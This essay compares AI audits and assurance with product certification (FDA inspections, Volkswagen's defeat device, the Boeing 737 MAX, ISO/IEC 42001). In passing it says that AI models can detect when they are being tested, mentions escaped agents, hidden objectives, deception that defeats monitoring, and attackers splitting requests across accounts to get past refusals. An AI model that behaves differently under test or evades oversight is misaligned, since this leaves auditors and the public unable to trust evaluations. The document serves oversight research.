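2. The laboratory tests samples. Its staff record how the kettle meets each section of the standard, and give a reason for any section they skip. If the kettle fails, they report the failure but may not redesign the product.
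3. Someone who did not do the testing reviews the results and decides whether to certify the kettle.
4. An inspector visits the factory before any certified kettles leave it. The inspector checks that the maker can trace batches, isolate faulty ones and report design changes, and that quality staff are separate from production staff.
5. The maker puts the certifier's mark on the kettle, and the certifier lists it in a directory.
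6. Inspectors return without warning at least four times a year, or at least twice if the maker has shown that its controls work and nothing looks suspicious. At least every two years, they compare a sample of the product with the description on file. The certifier can withdraw the certificate if they find a serious problem.

*OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020), an article by the certifier FM Approvals, describes unannounced visits as a new requirement in the 2019 rules.

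The certifier also has to prove its own competence. Accreditation is a formal decision by an outside authority that a laboratory or certifier is fit to do particular work. It is usually based on two international standards. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories, including their staff, methods and equipment calibration. ISO/IEC 17065 covers organisations that certify products, including how they stay impartial and reach decisions. OSHA applies both standards and adds its own rules. It assesses each laboratory at least every two years, and its recognition lasts five years and is renewable.

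OSHA can also revoke a laboratory's recognition, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (2/26)* (2008). According to a February 2026 OSHA notice, the agency stops recognising a test standard once the organisation that wrote it has withdrawn it.

The regulation requires laboratories to be "completely independent" of manufacturers, but manufacturers pay them. Since 2019 OSHA has interpreted the phrase to mean that laboratories must identify and control threats to their impartiality. Laboratories may also accept some test data from organisations that are not independent, if their procedures allow it. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 for self-review to 3 for an auditor who has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the audited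 company. A separate organisation that the audited company pays gets a 2, which is also about the best grade that most AI assessors could claim.

### When a manufacturer refuses an inspection

A kettle maker that turns inspectors away can lose its certificate, but the consequence is harsher for medicines. Under section 351(j) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a drug or medical device counts as adulterated if the owner, operator or agent of the place that makes or stores it "delays, denies, or limits an inspection", or refuses to permit one. Congress introduced the rule for drugs in 2012 and extended it to devices in 2017. The Code's *Prohibited acts* section bans putting an adulterated drug or device into interstate commerce, and a separate paragraph of that section makes it an offence to refuse entry to an inspector.

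Paragraph (j) of section 351 depends only on how the company treats the inspector. Other parts of the section define adulteration by the state of the product or the factory, for example if a drug contains a "filthy, putrid, or decomposed substance". If a factory refuses to let the inspector in, nobody can lawfully ship its drugs, even if the company's own test results are excellent. The drugs may be good, and the government doesn't have to show otherwise. Of the four readings of the void rule, this is closest to refusing permission, although the word "adulterated" makes it sound like a finding that the product is bad.

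A rule this severe needs a clear definition of refusal. FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives dozens of examples:

- leaving an inspector in a conference room for an unreasonable time without the necessary documents or staff
- stopping production so that the inspector can't watch it
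- handing over some of the requested records but not all of them
- deleting columns from a spreadsheet, or locking it so that the inspector can't search or sort it

The company can avoid the penalty if it has a reasonable explanation. It may require an inspector to put on protective clothing before entering a sterile area, or take longer to produce a very large set of records. It may also black out information that the FDA has no power to inspect, such as prices, most personnel data and some research data.

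An AI regulator could borrow much of this list. Under the FDA's standard, a developer that exported its agent's log without the approvals column would be limiting an inspection. But the exemption for research data would be a serious loophole in AI, where assessors often need to see test results and training experiments.

Two cases from 2026 show how the FDA handles obstruction. In one, investigators inspected a Chinese maker of cough drops in August 2025. The company gave them a logbook two days after they first asked for it, and blank spaces in it had been filled in during that time. Its chief quality officer also admitted to providing false test documents. FDA's *Xiamen Kang Zhongyuan Biotechnology Co., Ltd* (2026), the warning letter that followed, says that drugs "may be deemed adulterated" in such circumstances. But the investigators had also seen flies, apparent mould and a live cockroach,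 so the FDA could call the drugs adulterated without relying on the refusal rule.

The other company didn't produce its records. The FDA asked for them in January, February and March, and in June it put all the firm's drugs on an import alert, a list that border officials use to stop shipments. In its letter, *Yangzhou Hongshengding Chemical Co., Ltd* (2026), the agency wrote that it had "no indication of the level of quality assurance" at the factory. This wording is careful because it reports missing evidence without saying that the quality was poor. The letter relies on the separate ban on withholding records and doesn't mention section 351(j).

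The import alert is often the penalty that harms the firm. Outsourced Pharma (2026) counted 22 warning letters in the 2025 financial year that followed requests for records. In 20 of them, the FDA said that the firm was on an import alert. Only one of the 22 went to a US company. The FDA can act quickly against a foreign firm because the firm's goods have to cross a border. A regulator would find it harder to stop an AI model that people use over the internet.

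### PIP breast implants and announced visits

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier acting as a notified body. PIP had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial one. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The French regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then about 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

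TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design documents and quality system, which described the approved gel. It did not test the implants or examine the company's business records. Testing might have exposed the fraud, and so might the records, since PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it made.

The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old law to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. This rule was unhelpful for catching fraud, because a certifier who reads only what the maker prepares is unlikely to find such evidence.

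The EU had already begun to change its approach in 2013, when the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, makes these audits compulsory but requires only one every five years, in addition to yearly audits that the notified body may announce. During an unannounced audit, the notified body must test a sample of recent products or check the manufacturing process. For the riskiest devices, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials the manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it produced. An AI assessor does the same kind of check when reconciling a developer's chip-hours with its list of training runs.

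The frequency of surprise visits doesn't closely match how dangerous the product is. A factory that makes certified kettles for US offices can expect at least two a year, while a European implant maker may get one in five years. The 2017 US law that extended the refusal rule to devices also requires the FDA to announce inspections of device factories in advance, unless it has a specific reason to investigate. The FDA usually arrives at drug factories unannounced.

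### Volkswagen and the product that recognised the test

The Volkswagen case is worse for a certifier in one respect, because testing the actual product was not enough. Regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where it followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to detect the test. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

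Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had commissioned the work, expecting it to show that US diesels were clean. In the results, published in May 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which suggested that the method was sound.

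These measurements showed that the cars polluted but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars to fix them, with little effect. US regulators then made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. They could withhold approval without proving what the software did, and doing so led Volkswagen to admit in September 2015 that it had installed the software. The company then said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

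After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions it would not describe in advance. Since September 2017, the EU has required new types of car to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. It had been developing the road test before the scandal, and at first it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. A regulator that tests under realistic conditions has to accept more variable measurements, and manufacturers will press for a generous margin.

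### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated checks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees carry out some of its certification work. Those employees are supposed to represent the FAA, but the maker pays and manages them. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know about it were unaware of the change.

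Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who raised concerns.

The 96% figure is less informative than it looks, because most of those parts were probably routine and commercial flying became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating much of its work. A regulator that checked every part itself would have less time for new and dangerous features. The survey results are more troubling, because they suggest that the people doing the regulator's work did not feel free to act as a regulator would. The FAA also needed enough expertise, and enough information from Boeing, to recognise that MCAS deserved the agency's direct attention.

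The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. That November, it took back the final sign-off on each new 737 MAX from Boeing, and in November 2020 it let the aircraft fly again. The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limits self-certification of safety-critical systems and gives whistleblowers more protection. In September 2025, the FAA returned part of the sign-off job to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

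Much of what outsiders know about AI models comes from a similar arrangement with even less supervision, since developers' own safety teams do most of the testing. An assessor has to rely on some of that work, and could sensibly accept the developer's routine tests while personally repeating those for new abilities and the most severe risks. The assessor should also ask the developer's testers in private whether anyone pressed them to change a result.

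### Applying product certification to AI

The simplest rule AI assessors could borrow from product safety certifiers is to test what customers actually get. This is harder with AI than with kettles because a developer can change the product remotely. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that switched to weaker or compressed versions of a model when their servers were overloaded, without telling evaluators. They also describe cases where updates during a test invalidated earlier results.

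Surveillance after approval may be cheaper for AI than for factories, because nobody has to travel. Suppose a developer switches off a safety filter on 20% of days to save money. An inspector who checks on two random days a year has a 36% chance of catching it (1 − 0.8²), and checking on four days raises that to 59%. An automated check on 20 random days would catch it about 99% of the time. If the developer knows the dates in advance, the chance may be close to zero however many checks there are. The checks also have to look like ordinary use, since recent AI models can often detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did.

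Certifiers can copy the penalty for refused access without a new law by writing it into their contracts. The contract would define refusal as precisely as the FDA does, and the certificate would lapse if the developer refused access without a reasonable explanation. That threat works only if the certificate is valuable to the developer. Kettle makers accept surprise visits because employers need certified equipment. Most AI developers can sell their models without a certificate, so a developer that dislikes an inspection can leave the scheme. Brundage and colleagues note that product certification has often needed legal requirements to achieve full participation.

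Product certification is also hard to apply to AI because AI systems can change often. The maker of a certified kettle has to report any change to its design. Developers may change an AI system's instructions, tools or filters every week, and a full new certification each time would be impractical. US medical device law offers a partial solution. A company can submit a plan in advance that describes how it intends to modify its AI software and how it will test each modification. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works best for a tool with a narrow purpose, such as reading scans, because the FDA can judge beforehand what a successful update would look like. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model that gains unexpected abilities.

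The hazards of a kettle are also well known. It can scald people, give them an electric shock or start a fire, and standards writers have had more than a century of accidents to learn from. Nobody has a comparable list of hazards for advanced AI, and people still disagree about what would count as an acceptable result on many existing tests. Unlike a kettle, a chatbot may also have thousands of people trying to make it misbehave, and they will concentrate on whatever the standard left out.

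Certifiers can judge a whole batch of kettles by testing a few, because the kettles come off the same production line and do the same job. Sampling is simpler for AI in one way, since every copy of a model's weights is identical and a tester can't pick an unusually good one. But the same copy behaves differently depending on what people ask it and what it is connected to. A chatbot that passes every test may become dangerous when a customer gives the same model access to email and a bank account. An AI certificate would therefore have to cover a particular system in a particular use, including its tools and settings, and other uses would need their own evidence.

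### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

Companies can already get a certificate for AI, but unlike the kettle's, it covers a management system rather than a product. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires the organisation to assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it explains why.

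The certifier checks whether this management system exists and works as the standard requires. It normally reviews the documents first, then interviews staff and examines samples of records. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for these certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite its rules on impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, whereas the kettle's certifier follows the standard for bodies that certify products.

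Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. The certificate is evidence that an accredited outsider examined how Anthropic manages AI risks and found that it met the standard. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour, so the certificate isn't evidence that any version of Claude refuses dangerous requests or has no hidden objective. If a developer's tests show that its model gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts, the developer can record the result, assess the risk under its own procedure and have the right manager accept it. The management system may then have worked as intended, and the certificate can stay in force while the model still gives dangerous help in 5% of attempts.

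The certification rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbid companies from putting a management system mark on a product or using the mark in a way that suggests the product itself is certified. A developer that lists its management system certificate under "model safety" on its website comes close to breaking this rule.

The certificate can still be useful for claims about process. If a developer says that it reviews every new system for risks before release, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is direct evidence of whether it has such a procedure and follows it. But auditors look at samples, so the certificate can't establish that every system was reviewed. A buyer should read the scope statement, which may cover only some of the company's products, ask which controls the company left out, and check that the certifier is accredited for this standard.

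AIUC-1 and the AI Act's certificates for high-risk systems, which have been postponed, come closer to certifying the product because both allow for tests of the system itself. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. European standards bodies released a separate draft standard for that purpose in October 2025.

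## Reporting a finding and how far it can be relied on

A buyer usually can't tell from a certificate how hard the certifier looked for problems. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state this, using their scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

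| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to systems | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; chain of thought | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; compute records | White-box access to all models; training data; full compute accounts | Tamper-evident logs across all the infrastructure |
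| Access to the organisation | Written representations; a few interviews | Safety cases; decision records; past incidents; interviews across several teams | Any process, decision or relevant person | Several audit teams with full access; inspections at short notice |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Negligence; cherry-picked results; staff ignoring policy | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
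| Cannot detect | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Completely new ways to evade checks |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of API tests found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Compute accounts show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Hardware evidence confirms that the company kept to limits on dangerous fine-tuning |
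| Rough cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Forecast readiness | January 2026 | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-2, the auditor no longer takes the company's statements at face value but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors try to catch deliberate deception only from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-3, funding must come from someone other than the audited company. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side expects the other to cheat. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier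 developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

Each level combines time, access and methods, and an assessor may get more of one than of the others. An assessor who had AAL-2 documents but only two weeks to read them should claim AAL-1 and list what exceeded that level.

### Whether any audit has reached the second level

When the scale appeared, Fortune (2026) compared AAL-1 to the outside evaluations AI companies were already using. AAL-2 is a big step up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope of AAL-2 and above the broadest anyone has proposed, but proposes adding a check on how well the people involved understand their own systems.

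No developer or auditor seems to have publicly reported an AAL-2 audit by early December 2026, though a confidential one could exist, since most contracts are secret. The year's best-known engagements each fall short of AAL-2 in at least one respect. The investigation of OpenAI's escaped agents (described by Goyal and colleagues) and METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 were both far too short, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports drew on much more confidential material and may come closest, but AAL-2 also requires the auditor to reproduce some of the developer's tests, interview staff across several teams and check that the tested model is the one in use.

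Brundage and colleagues also expect accredited organisations to carry out AAL-2 audits, but in the same paper they still call for someone to set up an accreditation programme. On a strict reading, an auditor could do all the work for an AAL-2 audit and still not qualify.

### How a true finding can mislead

Even a careful audit can give readers the wrong idea about a company. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which someone treats a correct finding about one part of a company as true of the whole.

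An auditor may have examined only the company's safest system, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. Developers also run research models, early versions for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A finding that the chatbot refuses dangerous requests can be true even if an internal agent with no filters poses most of the risk.

With configuration drift, the model stays the same but the system around it changes. The developer might relax a filter, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model, so the system in use no longer matches the one that was tested.

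Responses that are safe individually can also be harmful in combination. A model may refuse to write an attack program in a single conversation, yet help an attacker who splits the job into harmless-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. Testing each conversation separately would miss this.

The last error is to infer from a favorable report on a company's public product that its model is unlikely to be stolen. The company may protect the product well but keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded research system. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

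For these reasons Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Few assessors will get that much access soon. An assessor who examined one system can still ask the company for a list of its other systems and state that the finding does not cover them. If the company won't provide the list, the assessor should report that too.

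### Carrying one claim to a report

Suppose a developer states that all 60 of its internal deployments last year passed a safety review. An internal deployment puts a model into use for the company's own staff. The assessor first decides which version of the review policy applies and specifies that a pass counts only if it came before the deployment began.

If the team that runs the reviews wrote the list of 60 deployments, it may have left out the ones that nobody reviewed, and no sample drawn from the list could reveal them. The assessor should compare the list with another record, such as the system that controls which models staff can use. The company should also hand over hashes of all the review files before it learns which ones the assessor will read, so that nobody can fill in a missing review afterwards.

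Now suppose that three of the 60 did not pass, and the assessor picks 20 at random. The sample misses all three only if they are all among the 40 deployments left out:

40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58 ≈ 0.29

The assessor therefore has a 71% chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 30, the chance of missing all three is 30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58, or about 12%, so the chance of finding at least one rises to 88%. The last column below gives the largest number of failures that a sample with no failures cannot rule out with 95% confidence.

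| Sample | Chance of finding at least one of three failures | Chance of finding a single failure | Failures still possible after a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 33% | Up to 6 |
| 30 | 88% | 50% | Up to 4 |
| 38 | 95% | 63% | Up to 2 |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | None |

A clean sample of 20 is rather weak support for a claim about "every" deployment. Under Zhao's decision rule, the claim would still be undecidable. There are only 60 files, so the assessor should consider reading them all. At two hours per file, that would take one person about three weeks, compared with one week for a sample of 20. If there isn't time, it makes sense to read every file for the riskiest deployments, such as agents that can change the company's code, and sample the rest.

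If one sampled deployment failed its review, the report should open by saying that the claim is false. A clean sample needs more careful wording:

> We chose 20 of the 60 deployments at random. All 20 passed a review under version 4 of the policy before they began. We did not examine the other 40, so we cannot confirm that every deployment passed. If seven or more of the 60 had not passed, there would have been less than a 5% chance that all 20 in our sample had.

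Suppose instead that one of the 20 files is missing:

> Nineteen of the 20 deployments passed. The company says it lost the review log for the other, deployment 41, when it moved its storage in August. We found no other record of that review and do not know whether the deployment passed.

The assessor should not quietly replace deployment 41 with another one, because the team that kept poor records may also have done poor reviews. If the assessor counts the missing file as a failure, the highest number of failures that the sample can't rule out rises from 6 to 11. The report should give both figures. Ghanem and Al-Bander would also want the report to state what share of the important records came with a declared scope.

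A refusal needs different wording from a loss:

> On 12 May the company refused to show us the review of deployment 41, saying it concerned a confidential project. It also refused our offer to read the file at its offices. The other 19 deployments passed, but we do not know whether deployment 41 did.

This record gives the date of the refusal, the reason for it and the alternative the assessor offered, so readers can judge whether the company was being reasonable. The assessor should use the pessimistic figure of 11 as the main one because the company knew what was in the file when it refused, although the refusal doesn't prove a failure. If the company had refused to let anyone check the list of deployments, the assessor should give no conclusion on the claim, because the problem would affect all 60.

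### What else to disclose

Government bodies have begun to agree on what evaluators should report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the system's exact version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so another model that scores 87% is not clearly better.

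*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the stage before the report. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. The document recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, and record any change to the prompts or scoring, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the evaluator tried one scoring rule or ten. It also recommends comparing automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample. It covers only automated tests, and leaves out attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results, so it would be little help with the 60 deployments.

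Some details should stay out of a public report. ISED would withhold dangerous test questions, working methods for defeating safeguards, and enough of the test set to prevent developers from training on it. Evaluators can instead describe how they built the test and give invented examples. Governments and the developer may need the full findings so that the weaknesses can be fixed.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for audits. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. The company could also correct factual errors in the draft report and respond to its conclusions on the record. This is reasonable if the auditor also records what changed. If the auditor describes a safeguard as "ineffective" in the draft and "in need of improvement" in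 the final version, an oversight body should be able to see the new evidence that justified the change.

### When a finding expires

A finding about the past, such as the 20 passed reviews, remains valid unless someone discovers a forged record. A finding about a system's current behavior needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would cancel it sooner.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the behaviour of the public product. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, and the auditor would downgrade or suspend it when one of them changed.

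| Finding | Changes that should cancel it | Changes that should not |
|---|---|---|
| "This system refused our dangerous requests" | New weights, tools or system prompt; a weaker filter; a new attack that works | A new price or a redesigned website |
| "Skilled testers could not get the model to do this task" | Fine-tuning; better tools; a new prompting method that raises scores on similar tasks | A stricter filter on the public product |
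| "The company follows its release procedure" | A new procedure; a release that skipped a step; reviewers now reporting to the product team | Another model released under the same procedure |

Some of these events are outside the developer's control. For example, a new attack published the day after the assessment can make the finding unreliable even if the developer has changed nothing. An expiry date helps with changes that nobody notices.

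Deciding how large a change must be to invalidate a finding is difficult. If every edit to a system prompt cancelled a certificate, no certificate would last long, but small edits can have large effects. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold. A workable compromise is to re-run a short set of tests after every change, and suspend the finding if the results move by more than an amount fixed in the original report. This would miss changes in behaviour that the short tests don't cover, so a full reassessment would still be needed at a set date.

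### Who appoints and pays the assessor

Readers also need to know what the assessor stood to lose by reporting bad news, most obviously the next contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

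An assessor can reduce this risk by having many clients. Independence rules in other fields often treat a client as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Staying below those limits is hard in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord would earn on average almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors should take on other kinds of client. Taking on other clients would be safer, since raising the threshold would not make the firm any less dependent.

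Assessors' careers and savings create similar problems. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and may still own its shares or hope to work there again. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. Excluding all former employees could leave too few assessors, so Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical job under a lead auditor from elsewhere.

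Non-profits also have interests to disclose. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists the institute's funders, who include current and former employees of frontier AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 certificate. No donor provides most of the money. Five developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had also offered free use of their models. None of this shows that AVERI's work is biased, and few commercial assessors disclose as much. A report should disclose such interests for the particular engagement, including whether anyone on the team has applied for a job at the company being assessed.

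### Reviewers who share the same blind spots

Assessors increasingly use AI models to read logs and grade answers. If the assessor's model comes from the same family as the one under assessment, both may miss the same faults. Adding copies of the model then helps much less than adding people with different training.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics to estimate how much less. Let *r* be the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about whether another will miss the same fault, and 1 if they always miss the same ones. A panel of *n* reviewers is then worth this many independent reviewers:

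*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent reviewers. At the same correlation, twenty reviewers are equivalent to about 1.9, and adding more would never raise the figure above two.

The effect on missed faults can be larger than this suggests. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, five independent reviewers would all miss a given fault only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). In another part of Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, some faults are invisible to every reviewer who shares the same components, and reviewers miss the others independently. With the same 20% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5 between reviewers' misses, about 11% of faults are invisible, so all five reviewers miss at least that many. Adding a sixth reviewer with the same components makes almost no difference, but a reviewer without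 those components could catch some of the invisible faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an ordinary internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure illustrates how their theoretical model works. They chose the inputs themselves, including an assumption that 90% of the AI auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, and nobody has measured these correlations in real audits.

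Some evidence suggests that the general problem is real. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which by the formula implies a correlation of about 0.44. They also cite a classic experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. The same cases tend to be difficult for everyone, so using a different model reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them.

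An assessor should name the AI tools it used and have a person or an unrelated model repeat the most important checks from the original records. Someone who reads only the first model's summary will miss whatever it left out. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat unknown components as shared, which is a sensible rule when a vendor won't disclose which model its tool uses. They also grade an audit on control of the auditor, shared components and evidence, and use the lowest of the three as the overall grade. A report should show all three grades, because readers can address a weak one only if they know which it is.

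### Who checks the assessors

Demand for audits is growing faster than the rules for auditors. Illinois has gone further than the voluntary White House accord by passing a law that requires an audit. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) describes the audit as a job for a profession that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI.

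Complaints about the accord from Desai and in Federal News Network show that audit firms have asked for rules. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts before work begins, published methods and independent quality reviews. Desai also warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design. Established firms, including Desai's, have a commercial interest in such rules, which would keep out cheaper competitors and favour the accreditations they already hold. The proposals are mostly sound, but somebody other than the audit firms should set the qualifications. Requiring long experience of auditing security controls, for example, would suit Desai's firm and exclude many people who know how to test a model.

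Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification and separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work under a qualified lead. Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent assessors, but passing an exam wouldn't make an assessor willing to upset a client.

Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an AI counterpart to the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit with the power to withdraw accreditation and impose fines, and its standards would need government approval. It could test an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. This would provide data on how often two competent assessors reach the same conclusion, which AI assessment badly lacks. The main weakness of the idea, as recent doubts about the PCAOB show, is that a government can weaken an inspector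 by replacing its board or cutting its budget. Brundage and colleagues hope to reduce that risk by giving several governments a say in appointments.

*Comprehension Audits* attributes a different approach to Hadfield and Clark, in which governments license private regulators to verify whether developers comply with the rules. Licensing would give a government more control over these regulators, but if developers could choose among them, the most lenient might attract the most business.

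Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, developers would each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate that each of the largest companies would pay between $10 million and $50 million. At $1 million per AAL-2 audit, even $10 million would cover about ten audits. Assessors would rotate between companies and could report interference through a protected channel.

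The fund would stop an assessor's next contract from depending on a favourable report, which accreditation and inspection do not do. But contributions would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked a report could stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie also want the first money to come from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. An independent non-profit would run the fund, but a compulsory levy would protect it better. Insurers could also pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, though they may have little interest in harms that their policies exclude.

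All these schemes could still produce audits that are a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company that has passed a shallow audit can point to it after an accident, and may be harder to criticise than one that was never audited. Brundage shares part of this concern, and worries that unrealistic deadlines will lead auditors to churn out "zillions of low-grade audits". The accord's timetable makes such audits more likely because it has companies hire auditors before settling the standards.

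Making shallow work visible is a better protection than writing more detailed standards, which may not help because a company can learn to satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. If every report stated its assurance level, the hours spent, the records refused and the systems left out, a buyer could easily tell a three-week test from a six-month investigation. An oversight body could also publish how often each assessment firm reports a serious problem. Inspectors should probably start with the files of firms that have never found one, although those firms may have had excellent clients.
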